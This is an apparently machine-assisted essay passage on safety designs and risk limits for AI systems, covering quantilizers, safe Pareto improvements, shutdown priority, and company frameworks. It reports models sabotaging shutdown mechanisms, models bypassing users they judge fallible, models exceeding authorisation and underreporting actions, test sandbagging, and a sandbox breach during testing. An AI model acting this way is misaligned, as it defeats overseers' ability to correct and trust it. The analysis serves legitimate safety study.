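Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

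The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base. This bound holds for any non-negative cost, so it covers crashes, lawsuits and harms that nobody has thought of. The cost must be non-negative because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality in the proof. One suitable cost is how much worse an action is than doing nothing, or zero if the action helps.

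Taylor also proved that no other design with this guarantee for every possible cost scores higher on the objective. Because a cost can fall on a single action, the guarantee requires that no action be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base. The best design within those limits raises the highest-scoring actions to their maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which makes it a quantilizer.

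*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Picking at random is probably safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. But if the rotten apple happens to score highest on the objective, a maximiser will pick it every time.

The guarantee weakens quickly over repeated decisions. Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 1, and the base has an expected cost of 0.000001 per decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then has an expected cost of at most 0.0001 per decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the base's expected costs add up to only 0.01, but the quantilizer's limits add up to 1, which rules nothing out because the probability of a catastrophe can't exceed 1 anyway.

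Even that sum assumes that each decision does its harm separately. Suppose a trader sells a huge block of shares on one day in 100, at random, and the market crashes if, and only if, this happens three days running. Under the base distribution, the chance of a crash over three given days is one in a million. If the objective ranks selling highest, a quantilizer that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.01 will sell every day, and the crash is certain. Choosing among three-day plans instead would limit the chance of a crash to one in 10,000. But the longer the plans, the less a quantilizer usually gains from choosing among the top 1%, because good and bad days average out.

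### Where a trusted base would come from

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, considers using a generative model of a good person as the base. A system that draws one action and takes it is no more powerful than a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing many actions and taking the best makes both more likely. The system can take an action only if at least one draw produced it, so with n draws the action's probability is at most n times its probability under the base. If a good person would find a solution once in a million attempts, the system needs around a million draws, and the probability of a harmful action could then be up to a million times what it is under the base.

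The post also suggests asking the model to imitate an extremely capable person. This helps, but it changes the base. If the description fits one person in 1,000, the new base could be up to 1,000 times as harmful as the old one, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses the new base could be up to 100,000 times as harmful as the old base.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and there is no very good answer. Records of what employees did are fairly trustworthy but may contain nothing useful for a new kind of task. A language model trained on human writing covers far more situations, but its training data also includes a great deal written by fraudsters. The model may also misjudge how often people take rare actions. If people do something disastrous once in a billion decisions and the model imitates them doing it once in a million, the guarantee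 is based on the one-in-a-million rate.

There are also practical doubts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that making an AI optimise less strongly would probably reduce its performance too much to justify the safety benefit. Someone who made a different proposal, commenting on a Forethought newsletter, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

A quantilizer also doesn't rank above its base. With q = 0.01, a company can rank it above any option that does more than 100 times as much harm as the base, but this is useful only if the company is seriously considering such an option.

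### Safe Pareto improvements

A stronger guarantee is possible when the danger comes from a conflict between parties. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send the army or only the country's leader. Sending the army is better for each country whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both commissions will therefore send the army, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war.

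The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, and they can't easily agree on a compromise. An offer of 1 each would appeal to a country that fears a war worth −3, but not to one that expects its neighbour to back down and leave it with 2.

The parliaments can keep the contest but change its consequences. Each parliament tells its commission not to send the army, and pays it as if a clash between two unarmed leaders were a war. The table lists the first country's payoff, then the second's.

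| Who demands the desert | Original game | What the commissions are paid | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whatever those choices are, both countries do at least as well as they would have, and a country that expected to get 2 still gets 2. A change that makes nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement, and Oesterheld and Conitzer call this one safe because it doesn't depend on how the commissions would have played the original game.

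It does depend on several other things:

- The commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and the presence of such options doesn't affect their other choices.
- They play two games with the same structure in the same way.
- Their instructions are public and binding, and each country's instruction applies only if its neighbour gives a matching one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.
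- They have no conflicting interests of their own, as Oesterheld and Conitzer spell out in the journal version.

The assumption about structure is the easiest to doubt, since people often respond to the name of a choice as well as its payoff. A commission might be bolder if it knows that no soldiers will die. Suppose the first country would have held back in the original game, leaving the second with 2. If the first country's commission now makes a demand, the second country gets only 1 and is worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters. The theorem then still holds, but fewer pairs of games have the same structure.

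Sometimes one party can make such an improvement alone. In another example, two robots share a resource, which Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both robots down. Robot 1's owner can commit her robot not to steal, while rewarding it as if it were still playing the original game. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard the resource. Both owners gain at least one point, whichever projects the robots would have chosen.

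### What safety costs the players

The relation "is a safe Pareto improvement on, or the same as" partially orders games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies this to an outsider who decides which game two people will play. She can rank some pairs of games without predicting how anybody will play. But she can't say whether Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, is better for the players than a game that pays each of them $5, because that depends on whether they would crash.

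Insisting on safety can mean giving up large average gains. Suppose two players will receive either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, with equal probability. Each receives 2 on average, so both would do better on average with a guaranteed 3 each. But this would not be a safe improvement, because the player who would have received 4 would be worse off.

Safe improvements may also not exist, or may take too long to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding them in their original setting is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The search becomes easy if the players can invent new, meaningless moves and agree on what each combination will lead to.

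In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. They found that safe Pareto improvements were substantially more common and more valuable when the players could also pay each other.

They also bring in outside bettors. Take a game of Chicken in which two drivers who both dare crash and get −9 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total. The drivers agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and then swerve regardless. They settle up so that each ends with what the written choices would have brought. If both wrote "dare", each has to end with −9, for a total of −18 instead of 6, which leaves 24 over. The drivers have sold the right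 to this money to an outsider in advance.

An outsider who thinks that each driver dares with probability 1/6 should pay up to 24/36, or two thirds of a point. The drivers split this, so each gains a third of a point whatever they write. They don't need to estimate how likely a crash was, because the outsider does that. The scheme works only if the sale doesn't change how the drivers play, so the price has to stay hidden until afterwards.

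Players may disagree about which of several safe improvements to adopt, and payments tended to make this problem worse in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side proposes, as long as it can't be safely improved further. The player who accepts is often still better off than in the original game.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) covers players who do have beliefs about each other, and whose programs "renegotiate" when their default choices would clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. Both approaches could suit companies whose AI agents bargain with each other, since one company may be able to inspect another's software or logs more easily than it could judge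 a diplomat's intentions.

### Keeping several utility functions

An AI assistant that learns what its user wants from her choices may find that several utility functions fit them. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes she prefers.) Averaging these functions is an unreliable way to compare plans, because the result depends on the scale of each function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that the user's choices reveal the order of her preferences but can't fix the scale. Suppose plan A is worth 10 under one function and −6 under another, while plan B is worth 1 under both. A averages 2 and B averages 1, so A ranks higher. Multiplying every number in the second function by 10 doesn't change any preference it describes, but A then averages −25 and B averages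 5.5, so B ranks higher.

The assistant can avoid the problem by using the intersection method again, keeping both functions and ranking one plan above another only if it is better under both. If the set of functions includes the true utility function, a plan that beats the status quo under every function in the set is guaranteed to be better than the status quo. In the example, A and B are incomparable, so the assistant has a reason to ask.

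Benavoli and colleagues study when an assistant will defer to its user. Their model builds on one by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. In it, a robot whose only goal is to satisfy its user's preferences can carry out a plan, drop it, or defer to the user, who then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the user, and dropping it is worth 0. Acting without deferring is then worth 1 on average. Deferring is worth 5 on average if the user never makes mistakes, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, deferring is still worth 4.1.

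A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 goes ahead without asking the user, because letting a user who errs 10% of the time decide is worth only 9. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot with no uncertainty about a fallible user's utility function never finds it best to defer to her. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned a single best guess from 30 noisy choices never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. If each question carries a small penalty, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a user who never errs.

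A user can also seem fallible when she isn't. Suppose she cares about both customer goodwill and fraud prevention, and refunding a customer at once scores 3 points higher on goodwill and 2 points lower on fraud prevention. If she has to choose, and gives goodwill a weight of w, she will refund when 3w is more than 2(1 − w), or when w is above 0.4. If her weight varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, she will refund half the time. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will interpret this variation as repeated mistakes, and if it is certain of that function, it will bypass her.

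When companies train chatbots, they usually ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure fundamentally flawed. They prove that if the user can say that two options are incomparable and the robot keeps several utility functions, deferring to a rational user is never dominated.

That result is weaker than it may sound, because an option that nothing dominates is only maximal, and acting alone might be maximal too. The robot stays under supervision in such cases because Benavoli and colleagues assume that it takes no action while undecided. If the user does make mistakes, whether deferring is best depends on the case, and a robot with no uncertainty still won't defer. The model also assumes that the robot's only goal is to satisfy the user's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues accept that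 the guarantees can fail if the robot and the user disagree about the facts.

### Putting shutdown first

They take a different approach to switching a robot off. Earlier work by Elliott Thornley suggested that a useful robot will often prefer its shutdown button either pressed or unpressed, and will then try to bring about whichever it prefers. Giving the robot a bonus for doing what the user says about shutdown doesn't solve this. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 3, the robot gains more by disobeying when at least 34 tasks remain. If the bonus is infinite, the robot can no longer tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5.

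Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic ranking, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and compares them by the value of the work only if they tie. No amount of work can then make up for disobedience. (The "non-Archimedean" of the title refers to values like this, where enough small gains never add up to a large one.)

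A rule with absolute priority has to be very clear. If "do not kill" came first, a robot might refuse to drive anywhere, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that "shut down when told" is much clearer, provided something can take over safely, as a pilot does from an autopilot. But a robot that is unsure whether its work might interfere with its shutdown button could still spend all its time checking the button's wiring.

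They leave open how to build such a priority into a real system. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

Strict priority may also be unnecessary. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that a theorem of this type describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying a shutdown order and dodging it, so its preferences may change once it receives one.

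### Are the weaker assumptions easier to justify?

None of these designs requires a description of the ideal AI, but each depends on a different condition. A quantilizer's base distribution must rarely produce harmful actions, the representatives in a safe Pareto improvement must play similar games in the same way, and an assistant with several utility functions must have the true one among them.

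To be 95% confident that a base's chance of catastrophe is below 0.000001 per decision, a company needs about 3 million decisions without a catastrophe. Testing a quantilizer with q = 0.01 directly against the corresponding limit of 0.0001 would take only about 30,000. But if people have been making such decisions for years, the 3 million may already be on record, while the direct test means risking a catastrophe 30,000 times. The records also come from ordinary work, whereas an AI might recognise a test. A company that uses a language model as its base loses most of these advantages.

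Companies may find it easier to make sure that software plays similar games in the same way. They can run an agent thousands of times on games that differ only in their labels. They can also hide the labels so that the agent sees only the payoffs, whereas human negotiators can't forget what they are negotiating about. The companies would still have to verify each other's commitments, which is probably harder than checking their own agents.

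The hardest assumption to justify is that a set of utility functions includes the true one. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model depleted whatever its objective left out, and a set gives no protection if every function in it leaves out the same thing. Adding functions makes this less likely, but it also leaves more plans incomparable, until the assistant has to ask the user about almost everything. If the user keeps rejecting plans that score higher under every function, either she keeps making mistakes or the set is missing something. Even if she accepts them all, the set may be incomplete, because the missing value may not have mattered in any of those choices.

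## Choosing when options cannot be ranked or none is safe enough

A company that can't rank two deployments still has to choose, because leaving the model switched off is one of the options. It has nobody to ask, whereas an AI assistant that can't rank two plans can ask its user. The company may also find that every option is too dangerous, even the one it ranks first.

### Maximal and optimal choices

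In an old philosophical joke, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Sen used the story in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* to separate maximal options from best ones, which he called optimal. If the donkey considers the haystacks equally good, both are optimal. If it can't compare them, neither is optimal, but both are maximal because it ranks no other option above them. Starving is neither optimal nor maximal, because either haystack is better. A donkey that can't compare the haystacks will therefore starve if it insists on an optimal choice, but it can eat if it accepts a maximal one. Sen concluded that a reasonable chooser needs only a maximal option.

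A company that keeps a model in-house until somebody proves which release plan is best is a little like Buridan's donkey, which starves because it can't choose between two piles of hay. But starving is clearly worse than eating, whereas keeping the model in-house may well be maximal too, meaning that no other option is better. It could be the right choice, but the company needs a reason for it, and being unable to rank the release plans is not a reason.

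Treating incomparable options as ties does no harm in a single choice, since it only makes every maximal option optimal. It leads to errors when somebody reasons from one pair to the next. On the walk to school, the park would tie with the high street and the high street with Mill Lane, so the park should tie with Mill Lane, even though Mill Lane is safer than the park.

### Levi's stricter test

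In the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test for people who can't settle on a single set of probabilities. An option is "E-admissible" if it has the lowest expected harm under at least one of the probability distributions that the evidence allows. Maximality requires only that no single rival beats the option under all of them.

Suppose a company has a model that is good at hacking. It could release the model to the public behind strong filters, give it unfiltered to vetted partners, or offer it with light filters to customers who have proved their identity. The company doesn't know whether most attackers will be amateurs, who would try their luck with a public model, or professional thieves, who would steal a partner's password. With invented numbers, the harm might be:

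| Option | If most attackers are amateurs | If most are thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered public release | 9 | 1 |
| Vetted partners | 1 | 9 |
| Identified customers | 6 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that most attackers are amateurs. The expected harm is 1 + 8p for the public release, 9 − 8p for vetted partners and 6 for identified customers. If we know only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8, all three options are maximal. The public release is worse than identified customers when p is above 0.625, and vetted partners are worse than identified customers when p is below 0.375. But Levi's test rules out identified customers because they are never the best option. Whatever p is, one of the other two options has an expected harm of 5 or less.

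A cautious person might object that the identified-customers option has an expected harm of 6 at worst, while the other options could reach 7.4. Levi considered worst cases only to choose among options that had already passed his test. The best argument for his position is that tossing a coin between the other two options gives an expected harm of 5 whatever p is, so anyone who likes the identified-customers option for its steadiness should like the coin toss even more. This is correct before the toss, but afterwards the company is committed to an option whose expected harm could reach 7.4, which would be awkward to explain to its regulator.

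### Options on a par

Better information about attackers would settle the company's problem, but some pairs of options might stay unranked even if everybody knew all the facts. The usual evidence for this is the small-improvement argument, which the street lamp on Mill Lane illustrated. If improving one option slightly still doesn't make it better than the other, the two can't have been equal.

Many philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks they may instead be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

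One of her arguments compares Mozart with Michelangelo by way of an imaginary, dreadful painter called Talentlessi. Mozart was plainly a better artist than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a line of painters, each very slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. If a tiny improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Critics find this suspiciously like the argument that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains you take away. John Broome, for instance, has argued that in such cases it is vague which option is better, and that no fourth relation is needed.

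The dispute has some practical importance. If two deployments are incomparable, a company may as well pick either. If they are on a par, Chang says, "it may matter very much which you choose", and the chooser can create a reason by committing to what one of the options stands for. For example, a company might commit to never exposing the public to a risk that its own staff wouldn't take, and choose accordingly. Unlike a coin toss, this commitment would let the company explain its choice and choose the same way next time.

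### Rules for picking one

Minimax regret is a popular rule for choosing when probabilities are unclear. The regret of an option is the extra harm it does compared with the best option in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the hacking example, the public release has its largest regret when p is 0.8. Its expected harm is then 7.4, compared with 2.6 for vetted partners, so its regret is 4.8. Vetted partners have the same largest regret, when p is 0.2. For identified customers, the largest regret is 3.4. Minimax regret therefore picks the one option that Levi's test rules out, and a company that hasn't chosen its rule beforehand could use whichever one gives the answer it wants.

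Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change which option the rule selects. Suppose option X causes a harm of 4 in one scenario and 8 in another, and option Y causes 7 and 4. The largest regrets are 4 for X and 3 for Y, so the company picks Y. If someone adds option Z, which causes harms of 1 and 12, the largest regrets become 4 for X, 6 for Y and 8 for Z, and the company picks X. A manager who prefers X could therefore get it chosen by proposing Z.

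Reversibility is a simpler tie-breaker. Suppose two plans each have a 10% chance of going wrong and then doing 1 unit of harm a month. The company would notice the problem after three months and could withdraw the first plan, but the second would run for five years. The expected harm is 0.3 units for the first plan and 6 units for the second. A careful ranking would already include this difference. Reversibility is most useful as a separate rule when the company suspects that its list of harms is incomplete, because withdrawing a model also stops unlisted harms. It helps little if the damage happens all at once. It also helps less when options are on a par, because no new fact will settle the choice, although people may still change their minds about what matters.

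### Can an incomplete ranking be exploited?

A long-standing objection to incomplete rankings is that a series of permissible choices can leave someone worse off. Suppose a company gives its model to vetted partners and audits them every month. It can't rank this against a filtered public release, so it agrees when an executive proposes the release. A year later, another executive proposes going back to vetted partners, but without the audits. The company can't rank that against the public release either, so it agrees again. It now has its original arrangement without the audits, which is clearly less safe, even though neither new option ranked below the one it replaced.

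Philosophers call the commercial version a money pump, because a trader could charge a small fee for each swap and then start again. A complete and consistent ranking prevents this. If the public release had been at least as safe as release to audited partners, it would have been safer than release to unaudited ones, and the company would have refused the second swap.

An incomplete ranking allows this sequence but doesn't require it. A company can adopt an extra rule, such as never choosing an option that ranks below one it has already turned down. Elliott Thornley defended a rule like this in 2023. The rule lets the company move to the public release but not from there to unaudited partners, because it has already turned down audited ones. If the company could foresee both proposals, it could also reject any plan that ends with unaudited partners.

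Critics find it odd that, under this rule, two companies with the same options and the same evidence might have to choose differently because of something one of them turned down years ago. The rule also forbids more options as refusals accumulate, so the company gradually comes to act as if its ranking were complete. Neither point seems very damaging. Institutions often follow precedent, and the company can drop the restriction if new evidence changes the ranking itself, for example by showing that the audits never caught anything. But because executives leave, somebody has to write down what the company turned down and why.

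### Who should settle a hard choice

If two options are on a par, the choice partly expresses what the chooser stands for, and it isn't obvious that the developer should make it. Chang developed her account for one person weighing her own options. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) address who should choose by applying her account to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. In their view, this makes every such choice political.

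Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's 2019 version of the paper describes a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. It wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon answered that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a high-stakes task. Both could be right about the facts. The ACLU was judging what might happen to the public if police used the service carelessly, while Amazon was judging how the service worked when customers followed its advice. More tests at either setting wouldn't show which of these standards should define "safe".

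Dobbe and colleagues think people usually respond to this kind of vagueness in one of several incomplete ways. Some believe a precise answer exists and collect more data about what people prefer. Others believe the values can't be reconciled and may refuse the system altogether. Still others settle on a working definition, such as a fairness statistic, and build to that. All of these responses can be useful, but none settles whose view should prevail. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to identify the hard choices early and bring them to the people affected, rather than make the choices on their behalf. They also want developers to provide channels for dissent, and they treat dissent as information that the current design is wrong.

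This is more convincing about who should be heard than about how to decide. If patients want a medical chatbot and nurses don't, a channel for dissent will record the disagreement but not resolve it. A general-purpose model may also affect nearly everyone, so somebody has to represent them. When the options can't be ranked only because nobody has measured how often a filter fails, measuring it is better than consulting the public. Public decision is best suited to conflicts that remain after testing, such as the choice between more everyday fraud and a slightly higher chance of catastrophe.

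### When the top option is still too dangerous

A ranking can correctly place a deployment with a 10% chance of catastrophe as safer than one with a 20% chance. Both risks are far higher than people accept when they board an aeroplane, so the safer deployment may still be too dangerous to use.

Even a limit on each deployment's risk may not be enough. If fifty deployments each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep that combined chance at 1%, each deployment's chance could be only about 0.02%. If the deployments would all fail for the same reason, the combined chance could be as low as 1%, but all fifty would fail together. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to state how many deployments it covers.

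A limit can also rule out every option, including doing nothing. In the earlier example of the night-time medicine chatbot, 6 people came to harm per 10,000 questions, compared with 10 if people waited until morning. If those were the only options, a limit of 3 would rule out both, and a company that applied it only to the chatbot would leave more people harmed. The company should instead pick the less harmful option and treat the limit as a reason to look for a better one. It shouldn't use this reasoning when doing nothing is within the limit, as it often is for a new and dangerous ability that people have managed without.

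### What makes residual risk acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues argue that aiming for as much alignment as possible is the wrong way to decide what to accept. Even a robot whose values closely match people's could learn something intolerable, so closer alignment doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also point out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST fully defines "acceptable". The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, and the NIST framework asks organisations to compare it with their tolerance. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions.

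The residual risk must be limited. Besides likelihood and severity, an assessor should consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can undo them, and whether many small risks add up. A frequent fault may be tolerable if its effects are small and easy to repair, but a low probability does not by itself make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable.

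Even a small risk must be justified, because it can be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or on users who have no real alternative. Van Lier and colleagues note that people may put up with a technology because they lack information or choices, so wide use doesn't prove that its risks are ethically acceptable.

The assessment must also be modifiable. In the paper's playground example, hotter summers have led to children burning themselves on equipment that used to be safe, so the old verdict no longer holds even though no inspector made a mistake.

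To meet these conditions, Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in steps and treat each step as a social experiment that people can stop. Engineers first establish what a robot can and can't do, and make sure that its appearance doesn't suggest otherwise. If a robot has eyes that can't see, for instance, people may rely on it wrongly. The engineers then match the robot to a suitable setting and test what it learns in public places before allowing it into homes. Van Lier and colleagues compare this to living with animals, which people can't fully predict but can keep where surprises do little harm.

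The proposal doesn't specify how limited a risk must be, so two careful assessors could apply it and disagree. It also depends on learning from mistakes, which makes sense for a household robot that may break a vase. If an experiment's first failure could be a catastrophe, nobody would have a chance to learn from it, so the first condition would have to exclude that experiment in advance.

### How companies and regulators set limits now

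Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, a common principle is that operators should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

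AI developers mostly base their risk limits on what a model can do. For example, a developer might set a capability threshold at the ability to help a novice make a known weapon, and take some precaution when a model reaches it. Capabilities are easier to test than the probability of an attack, but these thresholds leave out who might want to attack, what other resources they have and how well the safeguards work. They are also of little use for harms such as discrimination, which don't depend on a model reaching a new level of ability.

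Developers also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's thresholds as tripwires that lead to outcomes such as stopping development, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's as ladders on which each rung brings stricter safeguards. They find that developers apply thresholds so unevenly that regulators and customers struggle to understand the risks or the developers' decisions. They list making acceptance criteria comparable across developers as an open problem. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

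Many developers also leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice requires. A margin allows for the chance that testers didn't bring out a model's full ability, that the model will improve after release, or that users will bypass its safeguards. For example, if tests might miss half of a model's ability, the developer should act when the measured ability reaches half the threshold.

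OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. It bars the deployment of a High-capability model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical one, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimized". Comparison is difficult even within the company, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU's AI Act, warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

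### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case, the developer's argument that a system is safe enough, can also set a limit, because somebody else can reject it. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI researchers use the term but omit much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly justify a single decision to deploy by arguing that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour in the finished model and found none.

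Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, these decisions might include which dangerous material to leave out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Without such careful decisions, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision somebody has already made.

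OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, partly answers this criticism. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Ziosi and colleagues raise a deeper doubt, that safety cases lose value when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, and a long, well-organised one may lead readers to overlook the rest.

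### OpenAI's stages and the model it held back

Companies can also add safeguards at each stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. During research, OpenAI confines a model to sandboxes. When its staff start using the model, OpenAI tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. When the public starts using it, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The early safeguards are important because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, as two OpenAI models did when they breached Hugging Face during testing.

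On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

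The model was better than its predecessors in one respect and worse in others, so it couldn't be ranked against them by dominance. A weighted total might have favoured release if diligence had been given enough weight. OpenAI used a minimum standard instead, so it didn't have to decide how much extra diligence makes up for a model exceeding its instructions. Outsiders can't apply the same standard to other companies' models because Jain's statement doesn't include the threshold.

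OpenAI had already slowed down twice that summer. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the original Astra in August because of the model's hacking ability, and that this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

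In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A company that can hold back a model can also release one, and the people who would bear the risk have no say either way. This is van Lier and colleagues' second condition applied to a real case. But a public body is not always more cautious. CBS News reports that President Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the danger to humanity a "hoax". Since nobody can promise that governments will accept less risk, the argument for letting the public decide has to rest on who is entitled to accept a risk for everybody.

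### MIRI's case against current limits

Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing for themselves rather than the institute, make a harsher criticism. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the documents stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities.

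Collman and colleagues think a company's framework should estimate the chance that the company will fail to foresee a dangerous ability, detect it or reduce its risk, and then estimate the remaining risk. The frameworks they found mostly listed foreseeable dangers and guarded against those. They compare this to crossing a minefield while avoiding only the mines you can detect. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that a very persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues think poor understanding is a reason to assign the danger more risk.

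A test shows only the minimum a model can do, since a better prompt or further training might bring out more, and a capable model might deliberately do badly. A low score therefore doesn't prove low ability. Skilled attackers look for whatever a defence leaves out, so a defence that covers 99% of possible attacks could stop only 1% of attempts.

Some of these documents are now out of date. OpenAI has replaced its framework, and Anthropic has begun publishing reports on its overall risk. The main complaint has held up better, since the December 2025 study of twelve companies' frameworks also gave all twelve low scores for defining their risk tolerance.

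Companies might reply that any number would be a guess, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can create a false sense of precision. Collman and colleagues want the guess anyway, so that others can criticise it. Giving a range would largely address both concerns. Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, estimates 0.2% from the dangers it has studied, and thinks those it hasn't studied might add anything from 0.1% to 5%. Readers can then see that the total could be anywhere from 0.3% to 5.2%, so better filters against known attacks won't settle whether the deployment is acceptable.

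### If every way of building it ends in disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AIs through training and don't choose the resulting goals. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people invented sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, a trained AI could end up wanting things that matched its developers' wishes only during training. A superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive and could defeat humanity. Developers would also have to get their methods right the first time, because they could test them only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods will cause human extinction, and they call for an international ban.

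Let q be the probability that a plan for building an AI system leads to extinction, and D the harm of extinction. The plan's expected harm is roughly q × D, because D is so large that other harms hardly matter. If q is practically 1 for every feasible plan, the plans effectively tie. Filters, vetted access and staged release then make almost no difference, and only not building the system ranks better.

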